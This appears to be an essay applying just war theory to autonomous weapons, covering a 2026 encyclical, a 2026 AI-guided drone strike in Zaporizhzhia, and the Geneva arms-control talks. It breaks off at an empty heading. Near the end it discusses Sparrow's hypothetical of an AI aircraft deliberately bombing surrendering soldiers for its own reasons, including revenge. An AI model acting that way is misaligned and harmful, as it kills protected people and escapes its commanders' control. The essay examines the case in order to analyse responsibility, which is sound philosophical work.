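# Just war theory applied to autonomous weapons and AI races

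## The just war tradition and its tests

Just war theory holds that war can be justified, but only if it meets certain moral tests. Philosophers divide the theory into three parts. *Jus ad bellum* covers the tests for resorting to war, *jus in bello* the tests for conduct within a war, and *jus post bellum* the duties that follow a war, such as reparation, trials and a fair settlement. Christian theologians did most of the early work, jurists turned much of it into law, and secular philosophers have led the debate since the 1970s. People now apply the same tests to weapons that select their own targets and to proposals that states sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

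Pacifists object to the theory because it permits war at all. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, the Catholic theologian Tobias Winright (2026) uses the peace scholar David Cortright's distinction between absolute pacifists, who refuse to take part in any war, and conditional pacifists, who oppose war in principle but accept force in self-defence or to protect the vulnerable. The conditional position is close to that of the stricter just war theorists. Against absolute pacifists, defenders of the theory usually argue that people may choose not to defend themselves but have no right to make that choice for a neighbour.

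Realists object from the other direction. *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026), from the Catholic publisher Word on Fire, defines them as denying that ethical concerns have any relevance to war, because war consists of violence and killing. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived the subject, answered them by pointing to how people behave. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of the rebel city of Mytilene, then met again the next day because many citizens had come to think the decision cruel. Governments also lie about their motives for fighting, which they would have no reason to do if nobody judged wars morally. This shows that moral argument is a normal part of war, but it doesn't settle which moral rules are right, and the tradition's answer to that question has changed several times.

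### From Augustine to Walzer

Around the year 400, Augustine, in *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean*, defended the wars of Moses against a sect that rejected the Old Testament. He argued that the real evils in war are "love of violence, revengeful cruelty, fierce and implacable ..." and the lust for power, rather than the deaths, since everyone dies soon enough. Good men, he wrote, go to war to punish these evils when God or a lawful authority requires it. He pointed out that John the Baptist told soldiers to be content with their wages and did not tell them to throw away their arms. On this account, the wrong of war lies largely in the fighter's state of mind, so a good deal of killing can be permissible.

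Augustine was gloomier in *The City of God*, which he finished in the 420s. He responds to the claim that a wise man will wage just wars by saying that such a man would "lament the necessity of just wars" if he remembered that he was human (English text at the Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, an online library of early Christian writing). War can be a duty, then, but a sorrowful one, and its aim is peace. A later chapter argues that everyone who makes war wants peace, even people who enjoy fighting, because victory is peace with glory, so a ruler's professed love of peace proves very little.

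Thomas Aquinas put these scattered remarks in order in the thirteenth century. *Question 40. War*, New Advent's English text of this part of his *Summa Theologiae*, sets three conditions for a just war. A sovereign must command it, since private persons can take their grievances to a court. There must be a just cause, meaning that the people attacked deserve it "on account of some fault". And those who fight must intend to advance good or avoid evil, so a lawful ruler with a good cause can still wage an unlawful war out of cruelty or greed. Aquinas treats war as a form of punishment, in which the prince does to foreign wrongdoers what a judge does to domestic ones. He allowed ambushes but forbade an army to lie to its enemy or break a promise. His question on war contains no rule protecting civilians and no requirement of last resort.

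Later writers supplied much of what was missing and moved the theory towards law. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who lectured at Salamanca in the 1530s while Spain was conquering the Americas, argued that only a wrong already suffered could justify war, and that difference of religion, the wish for a larger empire and the glory of a prince could not. He forbade the intentional killing of innocents. He also noticed that both sides usually think they are in the right, and held that although only one side could truly be just, honest ignorance might excuse the other. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), based the rules on a natural law that he thought would hold even if there were no God. He also distinguished what conscience allows from what the law leaves unpunished. In a public war between sovereigns, the law of nations gave both armies the same impunity,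 whichever had the better cause.

By the nineteenth century states treated war as an ordinary means of settling disputes, and only the rules of conduct in war still constrained them much. The UN Charter of 1945 formally ended this by prohibiting force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Walzer wrote three decades later, after the Vietnam War, which he had opposed. He argued that a state's rights to territory and independence rest on individuals' rights to life and liberty. Aggression violates those rights, so for Walzer the standard just cause is resisting it, whereas for Aquinas it was punishing a fault. Walzer allowed a few exceptions, including rescuing people from massacre and some cases of striking first.

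### The tests

Lists of the tests vary in length and wording. The table follows common usage, with necessity, accountability and much of *jus post bellum* drawn from Philosophy Now's *Just War Theory*.

| Part | Test | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jus ad bellum* | Just cause | A state may fight only to answer a grave wrong, above all an armed attack. | Kuwait had a just cause against Iraq's invasion in 1990. |
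| | Legitimate authority | Only those with public responsibility for a community may take it to war. | A government may mobilise an army; a mining company with hired troops may not. |
| | Right intention | Those who go to war must aim at the just cause and at peace. | A state that repels an invader and marches on to take the invader's oilfields fails. |
| | Last resort | A state may use force only when no less harmful means has a reasonable chance of working. | A government that bombs while a workable deal is on the table fails. |
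| | Probability of success | The war must have a reasonable chance of achieving its just aim. | A cabinet that sends a small army to certain destruction to save face fails. |
| | Proportionality | The harm of the whole war must not be excessive for the good sought. | A nuclear exchange over an uninhabited island fails. |
| *Jus in bello* | Discrimination | Soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians. | They may shell a barracks but not a market. |
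| | Proportionality | The harm done by one attack must not be excessive for the military good sought. | Levelling a full apartment block to kill one sniper fails. |
| | Necessity | Soldiers must choose the least harmful means that will achieve the aim. | If cutting a cable will silence a radar station, they should not bomb it. |
| | Accountability | Soldiers and commanders must answer for what they do. | An officer who orders the shooting of prisoners should face trial. |
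| *Jus post bellum* | Fair settlement | Peace terms must be reasonable and free of vengeance. | The victor may recover a lost province but not starve the loser. |
| | Reparation | The wrongdoer must make good the damage. | Iraq paid out about $52 billion for its invasion of Kuwait. |
| | Trials | Courts must establish guilt and punish it in due measure. | The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted three of its defendants. |
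| | Restoration | The peace should bring back order and self-government. | An occupier should rebuild courts and hold elections, then leave. |

A war must pass every test to be just, according to Philosophy Now, and several of the tests are harder to apply than to state. Nobody could satisfy last resort if it were read literally, because another round of talks is always possible, which is why the definition refers to a reasonable chance. Under the probability of success test, the fighters of the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 seem to have been wrong to fight, because they knew they could not win, yet few people are willing to condemn them. Some philosophers answer that resisting with dignity was an aim they could achieve, but a test interpreted this broadly rules out little. Proportionality requires a government to weigh deaths against goods such as independence, without a common unit and before it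 knows how the war will go.

Even discrimination has a disputed exception. Walzer thought that a "supreme emergency", a catastrophe both imminent and extraordinary, could permit a state to attack civilians deliberately. His example was the British bombing of German cities while Britain stood alone against Hitler, but he condemned the bombing that continued after the danger had passed. Many other theorists reject the exception, arguing that every government at war believes its own emergency is supreme.

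### Double effect and the risks soldiers should take

Nearly all wars kill civilians, and if every foreseen death counted as a deliberate attack, no modern army could fight justly. Theologians dealt with this through the doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Aquinas Online's *Just War* lists three conditions: the agent must not intend anything evil in itself, the agent must intend the act's good effect and only tolerate the bad one, and the good must outweigh the bad. The usual statement adds that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one.

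Suppose one pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that fifty people in the neighbouring houses will die. Another bombs the houses, so that grief will keep the workers at home. Both raids stop the factory and kill fifty people, but only the second pilot's plan depends on the deaths. The doctrine of double effect permits the first raid, if the factory matters enough, and forbids the second. Critics reply that intentions are too easy to redescribe. The second pilot could insist that the plan only needs the workers to *believe* that their families are dead, and that the actual deaths are a side effect. Most defenders of the doctrine reject this argument as too clever, but they have had trouble explaining exactly what is wrong with it.

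Walzer objected instead that the doctrine requires too little. A soldier can satisfy it by not wanting civilians to die, while doing nothing to prevent their deaths. He therefore required two intentions: to hit the military target, and to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians as far as possible, even at risk to oneself. One of his examples comes from Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War, whose unit threw bombs into cellars where German troops might be hiding. Richards shouted down first in case there were civilians inside, which gave any Germans there a chance to shoot. Walzer also praised the decision to send commandos against the Norwegian heavy-water plant at Vemork, because an air raid would have endangered the people living nearby. The Allies feared the plant would help Germany build an atomic bomb. The first party, made up of engineers, died in the attempt, and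 a second party succeeded in 1943.

Walzer gave no formula for how much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians. He said only that the duty stops where the risk would doom the mission or make it impossible to repeat. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state need not endanger its own soldiers to spare civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control, since a conscript is a citizen in uniform. Walzer and Avishai Margalit answered in 2009 that an army should take the same care around foreign civilians as around its own. Their answer fits the rest of just war theory better, since the principle of discrimination protects people because they are not fighting, regardless of their nationality.

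### Do soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill?

Augustine argued that a righteous man may serve an ungodly king, and that the soldier is innocent even if the king's command is unrighteous, "because his position makes obedience a duty". "Innocent" here could mean that the soldier does wrong but deserves no blame, or that he does no wrong at all. The main dispute in recent just war theory depends on that difference.

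Walzer took the second view, arguing that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another, whichever side is the aggressor. His example is Erwin Rommel, who served Hitler's war of conquest but burned Hitler's order to kill captured commandos. Walzer held Rommel responsible for how he fought but not for the war itself, which was his rulers' crime. The argument depends on how a person loses the right not to be attacked, which philosophers call becoming liable to attack. On Walzer's account, soldiers lose this right by becoming dangerous to others. Since soldiers on both sides are dangerous to each other, all of them have lost it, and those on either side may kill those on the other. Civilians keep the right, except for people such as munitions workers, whom an army may attack at work because they make what soldiers need to fight.

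The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argued against the first step, most fully in *Killing in War* (2009). Posing a threat cannot be enough for liability. If a bank guard draws a gun on an armed robber, the guard threatens the robber, but the robber gains no right to shoot. A person becomes liable by being responsible for a threat of *wrongful* harm. Soldiers who defend their country against aggression do not wrongfully threaten anyone, so they keep their rights, and the aggressor's soldiers wrong them by killing them.

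McMahan also argued from proportionality. An attack must do enough good to outweigh its harm, but an attack by soldiers with an unjust cause helps the aggression succeed, which is not a good. These soldiers cannot pass the test however carefully they aim, except in unusual cases such as stopping an atrocity. Conscription and propaganda may excuse them for fighting, but do not make it permissible.

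Replying in 2006 to an earlier version of the argument, Walzer said that McMahan was describing what individual responsibility would look like if war were a peacetime activity. Unlike robbers, who choose to rob banks, soldiers fight as members of a collective, under discipline and out of loyalty, with little reliable information about the cause. A doctrine that gave rights to only one side would also do harm, because both armies would claim to be the guards and treat their prisoners as robbers.

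McMahan accepts much of this as an argument about law. He thinks the law should keep giving both armies the same rights, because no court can settle during a war which side is just, but he denies that the law matches the underlying morality. His critics object that if responsibility is what counts, an official or a businessman who helped to bring about an unjust war may be more liable than a frightened conscript, and the protection of civilians then seems weaker. McMahan answers that most civilians contribute too little to the war, and that killing them would rarely stop the threat, but he does not rule out killing civilians in every case.

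The bank guard example is hard to answer, and Walzer's reply does not really answer it. Coercion and ignorance explain why people forgive soldiers, but people can forgive a soldier who had no right to kill. Walzer's case is stronger as an account of rules that armies could follow during a war, and McMahan largely agrees with him there. Their difference matters most when the proposed targets are not soldiers, because McMahan's test depends on what each person has done, while Walzer's depends mainly on whether that person is engaged in making war.

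### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the word "outdated"

In 2026 the Catholic Church, which had done most to build the just war tradition, challenged it. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February, and Winright counted more than a hundred articles and interviews that used just war criteria to attack or defend the war. On 25 May Pope Leo XIV, an Augustinian, published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) mainly about AI. CCJR (2026), a council of centres for Jewish-Christian relations, reproduces paragraph 192 and its footnote. In that paragraph Leo writes that just war theory "is now outdated" and complains that people have too often used it "to justify any kind of war", but he adds a reservation: "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". In the footnote, which draws on Pope Francis's *Fratelli Tutti* (2020),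 he warns that a loose reading of that right has led some to justify even "preventive" attacks.

Some journalists wrote that Pope Leo had repudiated just war theory. Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, told katolsk.no (2026), the Norwegian Catholic Church's site, that this depends on what Leo means by "war". Reichberg reads him as rejecting the nineteenth-century "war of choice", in which a state that believes it has been wronged may fight to restore its rights. Pius XII rejected the same idea in 1944, as did John XXIII in 1963. Reichberg recalled telling an audience that Ukraine was fighting a just defensive war. An archbishop objected afterwards that just war was a thing of the past, but when Reichberg pressed him on Ukraine, he said that was defense, not war.

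Both Reichberg and Winright also point out that Leo uses the tests himself. In paragraph 197 he objects that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and so violate the principle of last resort. In paragraph 199 he applies the principle of discrimination, insisting that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants, and in paragraph 203 he appeals to proportionality. Winright adds that breaking a rule does not refute it, and quotes the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's remark that the Ten Commandments survive their violation. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* cites the philosopher Edward Feser for a similar reading, that Leo rejects only applications of the principles that permit more than strict defence. Leo's comment to reporters on 6 June, according to Word on Fire, supports these readings: "In Iran, the criteria for a just war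 are not present."

Other evidence suggests that he meant more than that. That same weekend, Winright reports, Leo said that the theory came from centuries when no one could imagine today's weapons. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, ran an essay arguing that he "has a point", because principles that were clear when theologians first framed them may not be clear in an age of proxy wars and autonomous drones. In late June, 178 cardinals met in Rome. Josephine Peterson's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo’s consistory* reports that Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington saw broad agreement that the framework no longer helps. McElroy called it "a very elastic set of criteria" that governments can easily manipulate. He also said that military force is sometimes morally legitimate, but that it is a mistake to call any war just. By September, in *With Pope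 Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*, he was welcoming the change as tremendous progress.

Word on Fire's critic asks what should replace the theory, and cites the scholar Daniel J. Mahoney's charge of "functional pacifism". The charge goes too far, given the reservation about self-defence and Leo's praise for soldiers in August (The Catholic Herald, *Pope Leo defends military service as a ‘noble mission’*). The theologian Anna Rowlands, who helped present the encyclical at the Vatican, described Leo's position better in an interview for USCCB's *Encyclical* (2026), calling it "just war theory plus". Leo keeps the old tests and adds conditions for an age of automated weapons. Paragraph 200, in Reichberg's summary, requires that people be able to trace decisions, that humans control decisions about lethal force, and that states agree on an international framework.

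Winright and Reichberg are right about the text, because Leo cannot condemn a weapon for violating last resort unless last resort still binds. But he has narrowed just cause considerably from Aquinas, who allowed a prince to go to war to punish a fault, and it is not clear how much he has narrowed it. In 2000 John Paul II called it "legitimate and even obligatory" to disarm an aggressor who threatens to overwhelm a civilian population. Reichberg raises Rwanda, where no country would risk its own troops to stop a genocide, and wonders whether autonomous weapons might have made a rescue possible. Sending an army or a fleet of drones to save foreigners from their own government is not obviously self-defence in the strictest sense. In November, Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?*, found the Church still reviewing the doctrine and quoted Luis Parrales's call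 in *The Atlantic* for a "successor theory". That theory would have to decide whether to allow such a rescue.

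## A drone strike in Ukraine: may a weapon choose its targets?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, shaped like a model aeroplane, crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was trying to run away, and two men aged 41 and 48. Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, but these three deaths stand out because, according to Ukrainian investigators, nobody was steering the drone or could have called it back.

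The fullest account is Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in the New York Times on 24 August. It relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Before launch, they say, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and loaded it with images of the terrain so that it could follow landmarks with its camera. Developers had already trained its software to recognise certain kinds of object, in virtual reality according to a Ukrainian expert. Once near the station, the drone was supposed to pick out its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, and dive at it, but it hit the wall on the way.

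Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site, gives the investigators' evidence for autonomy. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so the experts could examine the terrain images and code showing what the drone had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. However, those photographs show two other drones that failed to explode, and the findings come from one side in the war. The evidence is good that Russia was flying drones of this type over the city, but a little less direct that the drone that killed the three people was one of them.

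The Zaporizhzhia drone was probably not the first autonomous weapon to kill. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, where a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian who made the drones, said that his side chose only the area and AI identified the targets. After the launch, he said, "we know everything will be dead". Ukraine has since tested self-targeting drones in Crimea, with no reported deaths. An analyst whom Kramer interviewed said the Zaporizhzhia strike was new because it was a documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

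### Was the drone autonomous?

Many drones in this war already use AI for what soldiers call the "last mile". A pilot picks the target, and the software steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the link. Kramer puts the Zaporizhzhia drone in a different class because software made the final selection. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, is not convinced. In *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview in Jacobin, he says "there's not an enormous amount of choice going on there", since people decided to attack gas tanks, chose the station and decided to launch.

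Sparrow compares the drone to the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that armies have had for a long time. It circles over an area until someone switches on an air-defence radar, then dives into it. A modern anti-tank mine also chooses its target in a sense, since it can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and some mines count vehicles so that the column is well inside the minefield before the first one goes off. He finds it hard to worry much about those.

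The usual definition covers all three. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this definition covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, some of which are decades old. Stricter definitions exclude too much. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and then announced that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A treaty with that wording would not apply to the Zaporizhzhia drone.

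Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tried to find a middle way by adding a condition to the usual definition. The weapon must be complex enough to leave some doubt about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. This condition excludes the mine, but whether it excludes the drone depends on how the software would have chosen among several tanks and pumps, which nobody has reported.

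In 2026, the experts who prepared the Geneva talks agreed on another wording, which covers only lethal weapons and requires that the weapon be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood reply that weapons built to destroy objects can also kill people, for instance when debris falls on a town. The drone is a fair example, since its software was programmed to find tanks and three people died.

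On the broad definition, this was an autonomous weapon, but so are some weapons that few people object to. So calling it autonomous doesn't show that anyone did wrong. Judging that requires looking at what people decided before the launch.

### The strike under the rules of war

In law, discrimination protects civilian property as well as civilians. An army may attack an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage. A petrol station can qualify, for instance if army lorries fill up there. The people who picked the station could have tried to find out whether they did. According to investigators, the software recognised types of object, and a propane tank that supplies an army looks the same as one that supplies taxis.

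Local air-defence officials call the pumps and tanks civilian objects. They say that Russia has also aimed its autonomous drones at military recruitment centres, which are much easier to justify as targets. Russia's reasons for choosing petrol stations are unknown. If this station had no military use, the attack was wrong before the drone was launched, and would have been just as wrong if it had hit the tanks perfectly. The doctrine of double effect could not then excuse the three deaths, because it excuses only the side effects of an attack on a legitimate target.

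If the station did supply the army, the attackers still had to judge whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the expected military gain. That judgment depends on what they could foresee at launch, so the final count of three dead doesn't determine whether the attack was proportionate. They could foresee that people would be near a petrol station in a city, and a direct hit on full propane tanks would probably have done more damage than a crash into a wall. The gain is harder to estimate. Ukrainian officials describe the attacks as tests, and if the main gain was learning how well the drone worked, the developers could have learned most of that from a mock petrol station on a firing range. In that case the attack also fails the test of necessity.

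The duty of precaution is the legal counterpart of Walzer's demand that soldiers take positive steps to spare civilians. Commanders must verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce the danger to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. A pilot with a video link can call off a strike until the last few seconds, but nobody could call off this one. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, but it lands soon after they fire it, roughly where they aimed. A drone like this one spends longer in the air, and its operators do not know exactly where it will strike. So they had to do more beforehand: look at the station shortly before launch, pick a quiet hour, check the approach for obstacles, and perhaps program the drone to turn away if its camera showed people. It is not known whether they did any of this.

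In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus thinks that just war theorists have paid too little attention to accidents. One of his examples is an autonomous tank that runs over a civilian while speeding towards a legitimate target. Nobody intends or specifically foresees such a death. But anyone who sends an unpredictable weapon into a populated area knows that such a death is possible, and Leveringhaus considers sending it reckless, with few exceptions. His example fits Zaporizhzhia closely. Even on the most generous assumptions about the target, the Russians sent an experimental weapon they could not stop into a city.

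### Would machines obey the rules better?

None of this shows that autonomous weapons must break the rules, and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin believes they could follow the rules better than people do. Sparrow summarises his reasons. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so its designers can have it wait until it is surer of its target. It will have better sensors and combine information faster, and it feels no fear or anger. Arkin also points out how badly soldiers behave. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines questioned agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

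Sparrow replies that discrimination requires a robot to understand context as well as recognise objects. It has to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, but it must also know that in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and that a tank in a playground may be there for children to climb on. It has to distinguish a badly wounded soldier, whom nobody may attack, from one lying in ambush. Proportionality is harder still, because the number of civilian deaths an army may risk depends on the target's military value, whether there is another way to destroy it and whether the army will get another chance.

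Arkin suggested that a human could monitor the robot's moral reasoning and step in, and others have proposed that the robot ask for instructions when it is unsure. Sparrow answers that relying on a human gives up the speed and radio silence that make such weapons attractive. It also requires trusting a machine to notice when moral judgements are difficult, even though it can't be trusted to make them.

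He wrote in 2016 that a machine would need human-level general intelligence to make judgements like these, and that it was hard to imagine one making them sooner. AI has advanced a long way since then, and arguments based on what computers cannot do are no longer reliable. But the objection still applies to a cheap minicomputer trained to find propane tanks.

Sparrow also concedes much of Arkin's case. There are few civilians under the sea, and warplanes, tanks and artillery look different from civilian machines. If an army confines its robots to such targets in a limited area, they might discriminate more reliably than humans, so he rejects the claim that these weapons are indiscriminate by nature. But he also rejects Arkin's use of human soldiers' actual conduct as the standard. Someone who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse this by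 saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow argues that because people are able to obey the rules completely, we may demand that they do. Sending out a machine that is bound to break those rules is defensible only if nothing matters except the number of dead.

This works well against careless armies but less well against a machine that really does make fewer mistakes. Every army knows that some of its attacks will go wrong through nobody's fault. If two weapons can destroy the same target and one kills fewer bystanders by mistake, the duty of precaution already requires commanders to prefer it. Some of the experts Kramer mentions go further and argue that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because ordinary bombs and shells can't detect what they are about to hit. That argument is serious when the target is legitimate, but it doesn't justify the Russian strike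 in Zaporizhzhia if the petrol station was a civilian one, because a more accurate drone would have been more likely to hit it.

### Respect for the person killed

Many people would object even to a robot that never made a mistake. Sparrow tries to explain why, starting from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that whatever one person does to another intentionally, even in war, must be aimed at that person "as a subject". Soldiers who hold their fire because someone is a civilian recognise that person's claim on them, and on this view the rule of discrimination is based on that recognition. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have considered the person or decided that he or she should die.

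Sparrow himself raises the obvious difficulty with this argument. It treats the robot as the killer, but a robot that isn't a moral agent is better described as a tool, and the killer is the officer who sends it. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away, and just war theory has not condemned cruise missiles.

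Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. He argues that what counts as disrespect depends partly on shared understandings. Almost everyone regards mutilating a dead enemy as a crime, for example, even though it causes no suffering. Opinion surveys find strong hostility to killer robots, and Sparrow takes this to mean that most people think killing by robot treats human beings like vermin. He concedes that a case built on convention is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", but thinks it strong enough to support a treaty. The argument is also vulnerable because conventions change with practice. If several armies use these weapons for ten years without much protest, it may no longer hold. That possibility is a reason to agree on a treaty soon, but it also suggests that the wrong is not very fundamental.

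Leveringhaus is more sceptical, because killing in war is usually impersonal. A mortar crew fires towards enemy positions, and the soldier who dies was in the wrong place. Leveringhaus can't see how a soldier suffers a greater indignity when an autonomous weapon picks that soldier out of three. His own objection is that a soldier can refuse to fire, or take pity at the last moment, whereas an autonomous weapon makes it impossible to revise a decision to kill. He admits that saving enough lives could outweigh this.

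Leveringhaus's argument is more useful than Nagel's for Zaporizhzhia. Nagel's principle concerns what people do to others intentionally, and as far as anyone knows, nobody aimed at these three. But a pilot watching the camera might have seen a young woman running and pulled away. Human control does not guarantee such mercy, however. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians whom they could see on live video.

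### Does bloodless attack make war easier to start?

The remaining argument concerns *jus ad bellum*. Pope Leo thinks that autonomous weapons undermine last resort, because a government that can attack without risking its own soldiers faces less opposition at home and may turn to force before trying everything else. Sparrow accepts this argument and adds that states are likely to use robots more aggressively in peacetime because no pilot can die. But he notes that the argument applies equally to remotely piloted drones and other ways of fighting from a distance, so it isn't an objection to autonomy in particular.

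It is also hard to test. Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia don't provide evidence, because Russia had invaded with soldiers years before. Leveringhaus points out that nobody can observe what would have happened without a given weapon. We can't know, for example, whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have gone to war if neither had possessed nuclear arms. His best example is the American campaign of targeted killing that grew in the late 2000s, in which small, secret strikes took place with little public scrutiny and outside the usual rules for war. He thinks autonomous weapons would suit such missions even better, because they can cross a border without sending or receiving a signal. The campaign shows how the temptation might work but not how strong it is, because the United States also used special forces and might have sent more of them if it had lacked drones.

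More wars would not necessarily mean more unjust wars, either, since some might be rescues of the sort Reichberg had in mind for Rwanda. Sparrow cites the legal scholar Paul Kahn's objection that a state carrying out a riskless rescue claims to act for foreign civilians but puts them in greater danger to keep its own soldiers safe. The objection is strong for anyone who agrees with Walzer about the risks soldiers should take, though people facing a massacre might well prefer a riskless rescue to none. The threshold argument is plausible, but so far it is more a reason to watch governments closely than to think any particular use of these weapons wrong.

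### Human control and the Geneva conference

Most campaigners want a rule requiring humans to keep control over the use of force, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The Geneva experts' 2026 report contains language on human control before and during deployment. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this is not enough, because when a weapon has no link to its operator, or jamming cuts it, only what people did before launch counts. In his words, the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". He fears a responsibility gap and wants states and the companies that build the weapons to be liable.

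If Sparrow is right about the July strike, people had a good deal of control over it because they chose the kind of target, the place and the time. Human control makes it easier to say who decided to attack, but people can still decide to attack a petrol station. A rule requiring human control therefore has to come with limits on where such weapons may operate, for how long and against what.

States had a chance to begin writing such rules in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower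 timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted at the United Nations for a resolution on the subject. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate". Activists also blamed the United States. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) notes that both countries are leading developers of AI weapons and want fewer restrictions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement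 but admitted that the Secretary-General had hoped for a binding agreement this year.

On 21 November, states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The mandate does not specify what the instrument should contain or whether it will be binding. States would need another decision at a later meeting to turn it into a binding protocol, and Russia or any other party could block that decision too.

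## A robot bombs surrendering soldiers: who is responsible?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a far more independent machine than the Zaporizhzhia drone. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI knows what it is doing and acts for reasons, not because of a targeting error or misunderstood orders. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wants to frighten other enemy troops or avenge robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

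Sparrow thinks that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the people it kills. One reason is his argument from respect, to which he adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A more practical reason is that rules such as discrimination govern people's decisions, and courts cannot enforce them if they can't find the person who decided. Sparrow allows that in some accidents nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

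### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The programmers could fairly be blamed if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

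Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. But he thinks that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, so convicting the commander would punish one agent for another's decision.

The last candidate is the machine itself. People could dock its wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that moves us. If we punished it and then learned that another robot had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the first one. A machine like that would be a moral person whose army would have to mourn it like any other soldier, so sending it into battle would still put a person at risk.

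Sparrow uses child soldiers to show how something can act for itself without being responsible. Children can plan and choose, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they don't understand enough to deserve punishment for killing. He expects robots to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. His argument can be set out like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
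2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible for it.
4. We cannot hold the weapon responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no one else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) reports that Matthias thought a gap opens when designers build a system to adapt to its surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what it will do. Sparrow's gap also requires the machine to act on reasons and ends of its own.

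### Can the commander answer for the machine?

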